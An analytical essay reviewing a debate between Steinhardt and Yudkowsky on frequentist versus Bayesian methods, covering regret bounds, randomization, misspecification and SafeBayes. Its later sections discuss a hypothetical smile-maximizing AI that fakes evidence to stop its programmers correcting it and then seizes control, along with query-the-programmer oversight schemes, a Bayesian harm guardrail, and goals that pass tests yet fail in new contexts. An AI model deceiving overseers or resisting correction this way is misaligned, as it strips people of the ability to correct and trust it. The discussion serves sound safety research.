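One reader found this unambitious, because a method could predict college grades as well as the best single question on the SAT, an American admissions test, and still be poor. The reader thought counting correct answers would probably do better. Steinhardt replied that the count can be added as another expert. With more data, the learner can also compete with combinations of experts. Ignoring constants, getting within ε of the best single expert takes (ln n)/ε² rounds, and getting within ε of the best combination of all n experts takes n/ε² rounds. For 100 questions and ε = 0.1, that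 is about 460 rounds for the best single expert and 10,000 for the best combination.

One commenter raised a more serious objection to the claim that online learning does without assumptions. Suppose that each race has two horses and that the experts include every possible sequence of T bets. Then n = 2^T and ln n = T ln 2, so the bound is √(ln 2 / 2), or about 0.59, however long the betting goes on. One of these experts is right about every race, so the learner's regret equals its average loss, and betting by coin flip achieves 0.5, which is better than the bound. The commenter argued that online learning moves the structural assumptions into the choice of experts, much as a Bayesian puts them into the prior, and thought that a list of experts was cruder than a prior because a model is either on the list or not.

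Steinhardt first answered that the number of people betting is a constant. He then agreed that no method can keep up with "super-people" who mix and match other people's bets from race to race, and that progress generally requires structural assumptions. He still thought it remarkable that the bound holds when the data are correlated or even adversarial, and when the true hypothesis is not among the models.

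A learner can compete with more than a few fixed experts without having to compete with every possible sequence. Suppose there are two experts and 10,000 races, and the learner wants to compete with every strategy that switches between the experts at most ten times. There are about e^77.7 such strategies, which gives a regret bound of about 0.06. So the learner can allow for some changes in which expert is best, but has to decide in advance how many.

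The list of experts can also be less crude than the commenter thought. If the experts start with unequal weights wᵢ that add up to 1, the ln n in the bound for expert i becomes ln(1/wᵢ). These weights look exactly like a prior, but they don't have to express a belief. Grünwald, a Dutch statistician, treats them as a matter of luck in *Lucky Ockham*, a talk for philosophers. If an expert with a high starting weight predicts well, the bound is tight, and if not, the bound is looser but still holds.

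The commenter was right that someone has to choose the list, and that a bad choice makes the guarantee worthless. But the list only has to contain something that predicts well. This is a weaker assumption than the usual Bayesian one, because a Bayesian who claims optimal average performance needs the prior to describe how the data arise.

### Randomness and adversaries

Step 2 of the algorithm picks an expert at random, and Yudkowsky had objected to that kind of step six years before Steinhardt's post. In *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (2008), he examined two versions of a similar method for yes-or-no predictions. Both halve the weight of every expert that is wrong. The deterministic version predicts whatever has more weight behind it, and the randomized version predicts each answer with probability proportional to its weight. If the best of n experts makes m mistakes, the proven limits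 are:

- deterministic: 2.41 × (m + log₂ n) mistakes
- randomized: 1.39m + 2 ln n expected mistakes

For 1,000 experts and m = 100, the bound is 265 mistakes for the deterministic algorithm and 152 expected mistakes for the randomized one. Yudkowsky was suspicious of this result because he doubted that adding noise to a decision could improve it. If 70% of the cards in a deck are blue, always guessing blue is right 70% of the time, while guessing blue at random 70% of the time is right only 58% of the time.

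He answered that both proofs assume the worst case, an adversarial environment that can read the learner's program but not its random bits. The better bound no longer holds if the adversary also gets the bits. He added that a lower worst-case bound on mistakes doesn't mean fewer mistakes in practice, and predicted that on real problems, where the environment is rarely an "adversarial telepath", the deterministic version would do better, as long as some of the experts beat chance. His preceding post, *Worse Than Random*, argued that if a pseudo-random search beats a systematic one, that shows how bad the systematic one was, since a pseudo-random program is itself deterministic.

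He was right about where the advantage comes from. Suppose there are T races between horses A and B, and one expert always backs A while another always backs B. An enemy who knows a deterministic learner's program can make it lose every race. The two experts' losses add up to T, so the better one loses at most half the races, and the learner's average regret per race is at least 0.5. A learner can avoid this by using random bits hidden from the enemy.

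But the learner needs hidden bits only when it must make an all-or-nothing choice. In general, Steinhardt required that the possible predictions form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two predictions is also allowed, and that the loss be a convex function of the prediction. A bettor who can split each stake among the experts in proportion to their weights meets both conditions. The proof above then applies to the bettor's actual loss without any randomness, even if the enemy knows everything.

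When the objection came up in the comments on his 2012 essay, Steinhardt denied that the assumption was unfair. He said that a learner can hide its random numbers, and that he would extend the assumption to any other part of its behaviour that it could hide as reliably. The essay had pointed to multiplicative weights as a way to play rock-paper-scissors that does well even against an opponent who has the player's source code.

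Steinhardt returned to the subject in a June 2014 essay on randomness. He granted that a Bayesian never needs to randomize, since a random mixture of two actions can't have a higher expected payoff than the better of the two, and he took this as a reason not to be a Bayesian in every situation. At rock-paper-scissors, for example, randomizing helps against any better player, not only a superintelligence. He also argued from software design that a component is hard to reuse if it works only when its inputs follow a certain probability distribution. Nobody can check that requirement from a single input, and every component that supplies the inputs has to meet it too.

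Icard's *Why Be Random?* (2019) explains why both sides could be right about rock-paper-scissors. The Bayesian argument assumes that the state of the world doesn't depend on how the agent chooses. If an opponent learns the agent's strategy before moving, that assumption fails, and randomizing is easy to justify. Icard also finds that, even without an opponent, an agent with limited memory can benefit from randomness while being ideally rational in every other way. Yudkowsky's rule that randomness never helps is therefore safest for an agent that has unlimited memory and faces no opponent who can learn its strategy.

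### A race in which chance wins

A commenter on Steinhardt's post asked how weighted majority was supposed to do better on average, not just in the worst case. Steinhardt asked what the average case was. The commenter said it was an expectation over the experts, their accuracy and the events, and that this matters more than how a method does if "the universe hates us". The commenter admitted that computing it might be as hard as Solomonoff induction.

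Another commenter gave an example that doesn't require an adversary. Two horses, A and B, take turns winning. One expert always backs A and the other always backs B, so each is right half the time.

| Method | Odd races (A wins) | Even races (B wins) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either expert alone | 100% or 0% | 0% or 100% | 50% |
| Random weights, halved after each mistake | 50% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
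| Follow the leader, flip a coin if tied | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| Pick an expert by coin flip | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Before each odd-numbered race, the experts are tied. After A wins that race, the first expert has twice the weight of the second, so the randomized learner backs A with probability 2/3 in the next race, which B wins. A learner that follows the leader always backs A in that next race.

Someone said that a monkey picking experts at random would beat both learners, and that this should maybe worry people. The example's author replied that the monkey can join the pool of experts, but that part of the problem is deciding how long to watch an expert fail before switching to the monkey.

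With η = ln 2, the long-run regret can be at most η/8, or 8.7 percentage points, which is close to the actual regret of 8.3 in this example. Halving the weights is much too strong a reaction to a single race. With the step size that suits 10,000 races, each mistake reduces an expert's weight by only 2.3%, and the learner is right 49.7% of the time.

This modestly supports Steinhardt, since a simple pattern, without any telepath, makes the follower of the leader lose half of what its experts achieve. But the follower of the leader is a poor stand-in for a Bayesian, as the example's author more or less admitted. A Bayesian whose prior included "the winners alternate" would soon be right almost every time, and no regret bound against these two experts guarantees anything like that.

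### Where the methods coincide

Experts can also give probabilities instead of naming a winner. Suppose an expert that gave the actual winner probability p has a loss of −ln p. With η = 1, step 3 then multiplies the expert's weight by e^(ln p) = p. This is Bayes' theorem, with the weight as the prior and p as the likelihood. The learner now announces the weighted average of the experts' probabilities, as a Bayesian would, instead of picking an expert at random.

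The guarantee is also much stronger than the one for right-or-wrong losses, where total regret can grow in proportion to √T. The learner's probability for the whole sequence of winners is the average of the n experts' probabilities for it, which is at least 1/n times the best expert's. The learner's *total* regret is therefore at most ln n, however many races there are. Grünwald illustrates this with two Dutch television weather forecasters. Someone who combines their forecasts in this way will never fall behind the better one by more than ln 2, about 0.69, in total.

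Steinhardt mentioned this equivalence himself. He told a commenter that the weights might have a Bayesian interpretation for other losses, but he didn't see how. For races with two horses, there is a simple interpretation. A Bayesian who believes that one of the experts is right two-thirds of the time, independently in each race, would halve an expert's weight after each mistake. But this Bayesian would then bet on the horse with more weight behind it and lose the guarantee.

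Grünwald denies that such methods are "essentially Bayesian", because the weights need not be beliefs and the bounds hold even if the weights are badly chosen. Yudkowsky can fairly cite the algorithm as support where it is exactly Bayesian, but even then the guarantee supports Steinhardt, because its proof doesn't assume that any expert describes the true process.

Having many hypotheses doesn't weaken the regret bound as long as the good ones have enough prior weight. Feder, Urbanke and Fogel (2025), in *The Universality Lens*, use this to explain why neural networks with far more parameters than training examples often predict well. They study a Bayesian mixture with a nearly uniform prior over a network's parameters, and assume that some setting of the parameters is true. The mixture's average regret under log loss is at most ε² + (1/T) log(1/w), where w is the prior weight of all settings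 within ε² of the truth. Many settings of a large network produce nearly the same predictions, so w can be large for a simple pattern even in an enormous network.

### Solomonoff induction without a prior

The same idea extends to infinitely many experts. Steinhardt used this extension to answer Myth 6, that frequentist methods can handle only simple models. He had in mind people who are Bayesians because they want to do *Solomonoff induction*, Bayesian prediction with a prior over all computer programs that favours short ones. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, describes it by imagining a universal computer, which can run any program, fed random bits. The probability of a sequence is the chance that the output begins with it. A particular program of L bits turns up with probability 2^−L, so sequences that short programs can produce are the most probable.

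In Steinhardt's version, every program is an expert, and one of L bits starts with weight 2^−L. If no program is the beginning of another, the weights add up to at most 1. Since ln(1/2^−L) = L ln 2, regret relative to that program is at most

√(L ln 2 / 2T)

if the step size suits L. The data needed therefore grow in proportion to L. Coming within 0.1 of the best 1,000-bit program takes about 34,700 rounds, and a 2,000-bit program takes twice as many. Steinhardt emphasized that the data need not be random, or even computable.

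Nobody knows in advance how long the best program is, so the step size has to adapt. In *Adaptive Online Prediction by Following the Perturbed Leader*, Hutter and Poland (2005) noted that an adaptive step size makes weighted majority complicated to analyse, and that nobody had proved results for arbitrary starting weights. They proved loss bounds for infinite lists of experts with any weights using a different algorithm, which adds random noise to the experts' records and then follows the expert with the best resulting score.

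In the thread, Steinhardt called his version superior to the Bayesian one. A theorem for the Bayesian version makes it possible to test this. Suppose that the data come from a probability distribution that a program of K bits can compute, and let L* now be the total expected loss of someone who knows that distribution. Hutter, in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, shows that the Bayesian's total expected loss exceeds L* by at most

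2D + 2√(L*D), where D = K ln 2

This holds for any loss between 0 and 1. If the data are perfectly predictable and K = 1,000, a Bayesian who guesses the next symbol makes at most 1,000 mistakes in total. The square-root bound above allows the online learner about 18,600 over a million rounds, but this comparison is unfair to online learning because better-tuned algorithms have bounds of the same form as Hutter's. For n equally weighted experts, he cites a total regret of at most 2.8 ln n + 4√(L* ln n), where L* is the best expert's loss. Steinhardt's version therefore has no clear advantage in speed.

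Steinhardt's guarantee needs fewer assumptions. Hutter himself says that expert methods do well in any environment but only relative to their experts, while the Bayesian mixture competes with the best possible predictor but only in expectation and for a given class of environments. Sterkenburg makes a similar criticism of the claim that Solomonoff induction justifies Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses. The proof that Solomonoff induction converges on the truth assumes that some program can at least approximate the source of the data, and the prior already contains that assumption. Steinhardt's guarantee doesn't need it, but ensures only that the predictor does about as well as the best program, which might do badly.

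Under log loss even this advantage disappears, because the Bayesian version is then the same algorithm and has the same assumption-free guarantee. Steinhardt suspected that the difference matters when the world is unpredictable in ways that don't affect the loss, though he had not worked out the mathematics. An example is predicting a whole video of each race when only the winner matters. Bayesian updating gives more weight to a program that predicts the camera noise slightly better, and this can outweigh its mistakes about the winner. Steinhardt's version counts only the mistakes about the winner. If one of the programs describes the whole video correctly, the Bayesian will eventually find it and the problem goes away.

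Neither version is computable. We can only approximate the Bayesian probabilities from below, without knowing how close we are. The online learner would have to wait for predictions from infinitely many programs, some of which never produce one, and no general procedure can identify those. Under Myth 3, Steinhardt mocks people who talk about "computable approximations to Solomonoff induction" as if the notion meant something, and his own version is open to the same complaint. Restricting it to programs of 100 bits, with a time limit for each, would make it computable, but could still leave about 10³⁰ weights to update after every race.

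## Wrong models, changed circumstances and AI systems

A regret bound holds even if none of the experts describes how the data arise. Steinhardt relied on this to answer Myth 7, that frequentists hide their assumptions while Bayesians state theirs. In *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* he wrote out what each side assumes and promises:

| Method | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Typical frequentist | At least one model in the class has error at most E | The method's error is at most E + ε |
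| Bayesian | The data came from the prior | No other method does better on average |

Steinhardt accepted that both assumptions are explicit, but thought the Bayesian one was rarely true and hard to interpret. For example, the prior over a million types of patient unintentionally made a survival rate near 50% almost certain. Since Bayesian methods often work anyway, he suspected that they rest on some other, unstated assumption, and wanted to know what it was.

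Under log loss, the regret bound for Bayesian updating guarantees good predictions if some hypothesis with a reasonable prior weight predicts well, even if that hypothesis is false. Under other losses, having such a hypothesis may not be enough.

One commenter objected that Steinhardt had ignored Jaynes's account of where priors come from. In that account, a statistician turns existing knowledge into constraints and picks the prior with the highest entropy that satisfies them, so the constraints are the assumptions. For example, if earlier measurements suggest an average and a typical error for the next measurement, the result is a Gaussian prior. Steinhardt asked what a constraint on a prior implies about the world and how anyone could test it. The commenter conceded that the example was not very explicit. Its constraints described how the statistician makes estimates, and the commenter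 didn't see how to derive them from facts about the instrument.

Leaving something out of the constraints also affects the result. If the constraints fix the size of each reading's error but not how the errors are related, maximizing entropy gives a model in which the errors are independent. The average of 100 readings then seems ten times as precise as a single reading, even if a miscalibrated instrument shifts all 100 by the same amount.

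Steinhardt raised a related problem under Myth 4, which holds that the prior hardly matters because Bayesians can share likelihood ratios. For every hypothesis, there is another that agrees with it about everything up to now and predicts the opposite from now on. The likelihood ratio between the two is 1, so sharing it doesn't help anyone choose between them. A commenter replied that the ideal, though impractical, would be to share all one's sensory data. That wouldn't help either, because both hypotheses agree about all the data so far. Choosing between them requires a prior or some other limit on which hypotheses to consider.

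### Robust statistics

Myth 8 is that frequentist methods are fragile and Bayesian methods are robust. Steinhardt answered that methods with weaker assumptions suffer less when those assumptions don't quite hold, and that the field of robust statistics deals with data that an adversary has partly corrupted. A commenter added that some frequentist estimators still converge on the right answer when a large part of the likelihood is wrong.

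Suppose nine readings are 10 and somebody records the tenth as 1,000 by mistake. The mean is 109 and the median is 10. A Bayesian with a wide prior who assumes Gaussian noise also gets an estimate near 109, because a Gaussian gives almost no probability to a reading far from the true value.

Bayesians usually respond by choosing a noise distribution that makes extreme readings less improbable. According to Jewson's *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026), the most common choice, Student's t, sometimes fails to discount outliers enough. Most robust frequentist estimators also don't correspond to any probability distribution for the data, so for a long time they had no Bayesian version. Newer "generalised Bayesian" methods don't need one, because they multiply the prior by e^(−loss) instead of the likelihood. This is essentially the multiplicative weights update from online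 learning. Myth 8 is therefore false, but Bayesians can adopt much of what makes the frequentist methods robust.

### Certainty about a wrong model

A model is *misspecified* if it leaves out the process that produces the data. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) gives a simple example. The model allows only two coins, one that lands heads 20% of the time and one that lands heads 80% of the time, but the real coin is fair, so both hypotheses are equally wrong. If 55 of 100 flips are heads, the likelihood ratio is (0.8/0.2)¹⁰, or about a million to one in favour of the 80% coin. A fair coin gives a split at least this uneven 37% of the time. With more flips, the Bayesian typically becomes even more certain of one hypothesis or the other.

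Their main experiment used linear regression. For each data point, they flipped a simulated fair coin:

- On heads, all the inputs and the output y were exactly 0.
- On tails, the inputs were independent Gaussian numbers, and y was 0.1 × (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄) plus Gaussian noise with variance 1/20.

The Bayesian averaged over linear models that used up to 50 inputs, or up to 100 in a second version. The correct formula was one of the options. The only mistake was to assume that the noise had the same variance everywhere, when half the points had no noise.

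For the first 100 or so data points, the Bayesian's squared error, averaged over 30 runs, was about three times that of the best available model. The posterior favoured models with many useless inputs. The Bayesian eventually recovered, but much later with 100 possible inputs than with 50. When the noise had the same variance everywhere, the Bayesian did excellently in both versions.

Standard Bayes still did well under log loss. It forecasts by averaging over many models, and this average can beat the best single model under log loss even though the models in it have poor squared error. So the experiment supports Steinhardt's suspicion that Bayesian updating can go wrong when the loss that matters isn't log loss.

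Grünwald and van Ommen's repair, SafeBayes, raises the likelihood to a power η, at most 1, before multiplying it by the prior. A smaller η makes the posterior respond more slowly to the data. To choose η, SafeBayes takes these steps:

1. Try a range of values, from 1 (ordinary Bayes) down to 1/256 in the main experiment.
2. For each value, compute the posterior from the data points before each new one.
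3. Find the expected log loss on the new point of a *single* hypothesis drawn at random from that posterior.
4. Keep the value with the smallest total.

Drawing a single hypothesis removes the advantage of averaging bad ones. To reach a given accuracy, SafeBayes needed about twice as many data points with the wrong model as with the correct one. That is about as well as one could expect, since half of the points were all zeros and provided little information.

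The authors admit that they chose the example "evilly", and they don't know how often real data behave this way. The example also doesn't clearly favor frequentist methods, because AIC, BIC and cross-validation, which are standard ways to choose between models, had severe problems with the same data. Cross-validation worked for choosing η, but only with squared error instead of log loss.

More data generally doesn't cure misspecification, as Jewson points out, and statisticians still disagree about how to choose the power η. Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, compared SafeBayes with four other methods on a regression that left out an important input. As the number of data points n grew, the power chosen by SafeBayes became roughly constant, while the power chosen by Bayesian cross-validation shrank roughly as 1/n. At that rate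 the prior keeps its influence however much data comes in. Another proposal is to pick the power for which data simulated from the posterior look most like the real data. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) proves that, in a Gaussian linear model with known noise, this check gives the same p-value for every power, so it can't be used to choose one.

McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, suggest a larger change. The ordinary posterior eventually concentrates on the single hypothesis that fits best, whereas theirs favors the *mixture* of hypotheses that predicts best, with a penalty for moving away from the prior. For the fair coin, it would settle on roughly equal weights for the 20% and 80% coins, which together give heads a probability of about half. If the model is correct, it concentrates on the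 truth as usual. But it lacks a simple rule for updating on one more data point, which many Bayesians regard as essential.

### The AI that maximized smiles

All these repairs assume that new data will resemble the old. Yudkowsky asked in the thread how Steinhardt's favourite algorithm would handle a case where the new data differ. In his example, a self-improving AI has the goal of maximizing smiles. At first it gets them by making people happy, so its programmers think it has learned the right goal. Once it is smart enough to understand their mistake, it fakes evidence to keep them from correcting it. Then it acquires nanotechnology and sets out to tile the universe with tiny smiley faces. Yudkowsky called this the Context Change Problem, and had used it before to argue against frequentist-style guarantees based on an AI's past good behaviour.

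The example is a realistic version of Steinhardt's twins. The hypotheses "the AI wants people to be happy" and "the AI wants smiles" make the same predictions until the AI has other ways to produce smiles. A preference for simple hypotheses may not help, since smiles are arguably simpler than happiness.

Yudkowsky's own rough proposal was a Bayesian AI that learns what its programmers want and asks them when its model is ambiguous, perhaps after calculating how much the answer would be worth. Suppose the AI is 99.9% sure that they would approve of the smiley faces, but would lose a million units of utility if they didn't. Acting without asking has an expected loss of 1,000 units, so almost any question is worth asking. But if the AI's prior assigns zero probability to their disapproval, it has no reason to ask.

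Steinhardt thought this was a bad test, because judging whether a method would pass takes a lot of vague argument. He found Yudkowsky's proposal interesting but short on details, and noted that Bayesian methods already tend to be overconfident in a particular model on ordinary problems. He still sketched an answer, in which the AI would use online learning with an extra action, "query programmer", that always carries a small penalty, say 0.001. The AI would ask while it was uncertain, and the penalty would eventually encourage it to act on its own. He admitted that this requires a way to bound the regret of the other actions from above. He thought the sketch needed about as much further work as Yudkowsky's proposal.

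The two proposals are more alike than they seem in the debate about them, and both can work if the right hypothesis is on the list. Suppose there are 1,000 hypotheses about which actions the programmers would approve of, and one of them is exactly right. An AI that asks whenever the remaining hypotheses disagree will ask at most 999 questions, since each truthful answer eliminates at least one hypothesis, and it will never take an action the programmers would reject. If each question carries a penalty of 0.001, the total penalty is less than 1. But if the right hypothesis is missing, the others may all predict that the programmers would approve of a disastrous action, and the AI won't ask before taking it.

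Steinhardt also doubted that the problem would arise, claiming that any agent intelligent enough to function near human level would be robust to changes of context. A commenter replied that such changes trip humans up very frequently and asked where this robustness was supposed to come from, but the thread contains no answer.

In a passage he labelled "mostly meaningless rambling", Steinhardt conceded that no method can guarantee anything without assumptions, because moving a speck of dust might make the universe explode. He considered assuming that a program of fewer than 10¹⁵ bits determines the utility of his actions. But every such program has a slightly longer version that behaves identically until his next action and then assigns an enormous penalty. A Bayesian gives the longer version a low prior probability, which Steinhardt thought ignores the problem instead of solving it.

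He has a point. If the twin is 20 bits longer, a prior that favours short programs makes it about a million times less probable. But if the penalty is a billion, the twin still adds about 1,000 to the action's expected loss, relative to the weight of the original program. So a low prior makes the twin negligible only if the possible losses are limited too.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Ordinary regret bounds need limited losses as well, because they grow in proportion to the largest possible loss. With 1,000 policies, 10,000 rounds and losses of at most 1, the bound is about 0.019 per round. If a loss can be as large as a million, the bound is about 18,600 per round, or 186 million in total, which would allow 185 disasters with a loss of a million each. Lowering the bound to 0.001 per round, the loss from one query, would take about 3.5 × 10¹⁸ rounds.

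A deeper problem is that regret compares the learner with experts who face the *same* rounds. Suppose an AI must press one of two buttons in the first round. One is harmless, and the other destroys everything of value, so every later action has a loss of 1. If the AI presses the wrong button, the experts also lose 1 in each later round, because their losses are calculated in the ruined world. The AI's total regret is at most 1, so its average regret approaches zero, even though a policy that pressed the other button would have lost nothing.

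A stricter definition of regret would compare the AI's results with those each policy would have brought about. Under that definition, no method can guarantee low regret in this example. If nothing indicates which button is safe, every strategy has at least a 50% chance of pressing the wrong one in at least one of the two possible worlds. A Bayesian who assigns the two worlds even odds does no better. To do better, the AI needs some prior information or a chance to ask somebody who knows.

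Minimax, which chooses the action with the best worst case, doesn't solve this either. A commenter on Steinhardt's 2012 essay had assumed that preventing an AI catastrophe requires worst-case guarantees. Another replied that in at least one possible world "rocks fall, everyone dies" whatever anyone does, so minimax gives no reason to try to do better in the others. The next person to reply agreed. They thought there might be a way around this within the frequentist framework, but that an AI would most likely need Bayesian ideas somewhere to work at all.

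Minimizing worst-case regret instead of worst-case loss partly avoids this problem. Suppose two actions both lose 100 in the doomed world, but in the ordinary world one loses 0 and the other loses 10. Their worst-case losses are equal. Neither action has any regret in the doomed world, so their worst-case regrets are 0 and 10, and a player who minimizes worst-case regret picks the better action. Regret is useful here because it leaves out losses that nobody could have avoided. In the button example, it also leaves out the losses that the AI caused itself.

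### Later attempts

Steinhardt continued his work on misspecification in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), written with Owain Evans, which examines methods that infer what people want from what they do. A learner can predict behaviour well and still infer the wrong preferences if its model is wrong about what people know or which options they have. For example, if a commuter walks past a café that she knows is closed, a learner that models the café as open may infer that she dislikes coffee. This is a problem for Yudkowsky's proposal, since an AI that asks questions also needs a reasonably accurate model of the people who answer them.

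Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed *infra-Bayesianism*, which they introduced on LessWrong in 2020, for agents whose hypotheses can't describe the whole world. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Suppose every second digit in a sequence is 0 and the others follow a pattern too complicated to model. An ordinary Bayesian needs probabilities for all the digits, but an infra-Bayesian can use a hypothesis that covers only the zeros and allows anything for the rest. The agent plans for the worst case among the distributions in its hypothesis. Infra-Bayesianism therefore combines a prior over hypotheses with minimax within each one.

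In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) proved regret bounds for a related setting. Each model assigns a set of distributions to each decision, and an adversary who knows the history picks one from the set in every round. The sets of at least one model must always contain the adversary's pick, which is a much weaker requirement than an exact description. The upper and lower bounds don't match, and the paper doesn't address whether a computer could run the method efficiently. The bounds also don't solve the button problem. Each decision has the same set of distributions in every round, so no earlier decision can permanently make it worse than its model allows.

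In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues wanted a guardrail that blocks an AI's dangerous actions. They use the fact that the posterior probability of a true hypothesis rarely falls far below its prior. If the prior is w, the chance that the posterior *ever* falls below δw is at most δ. With w = 1% and δ = 5%, for example, there is at least a 95% chance that the true hypothesis always keeps a posterior of at least 0.05%. A guardrail can therefore block every action that is too risky under any hypothesis with a posterior of at least 0.05%.

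This is a frequentist guarantee for a Bayesian method, and its proof resembles the one for the bound on how often a likelihood ratio reaches 20 by luck. It doesn't require the data points to be independent, and unlike an ordinary regret bound, it applies before the first disaster. But it requires the true hypothesis to have some prior probability, so it fails under misspecification. The guardrail can also be very restrictive. Steinhardt's twins, which predict catastrophe after the next action, never lose posterior probability relative to the hypotheses they copy. If one of them starts above the threshold, the guardrail may block everything.

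### Competence and goals in new contexts

Steinhardt's claim that a near-human agent would be robust to changes of context covers both whether the agent stays competent in a new situation and whether it still pursues the goal its programmers intended. The claim is more plausible for competence, because an agent that failed whenever its circumstances changed would hardly function at a human level. But Yudkowsky's AI is competent in its new context. It understands its programmers' mistake well enough to hide it from them, which makes its goal more dangerous.

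An agent can therefore be generally competent and behave well in familiar contexts without its goal carrying over to new ones. If training improved an AI's behaviour only on cases like those in a test, anyone who looked only at the test scores would think the training had worked.
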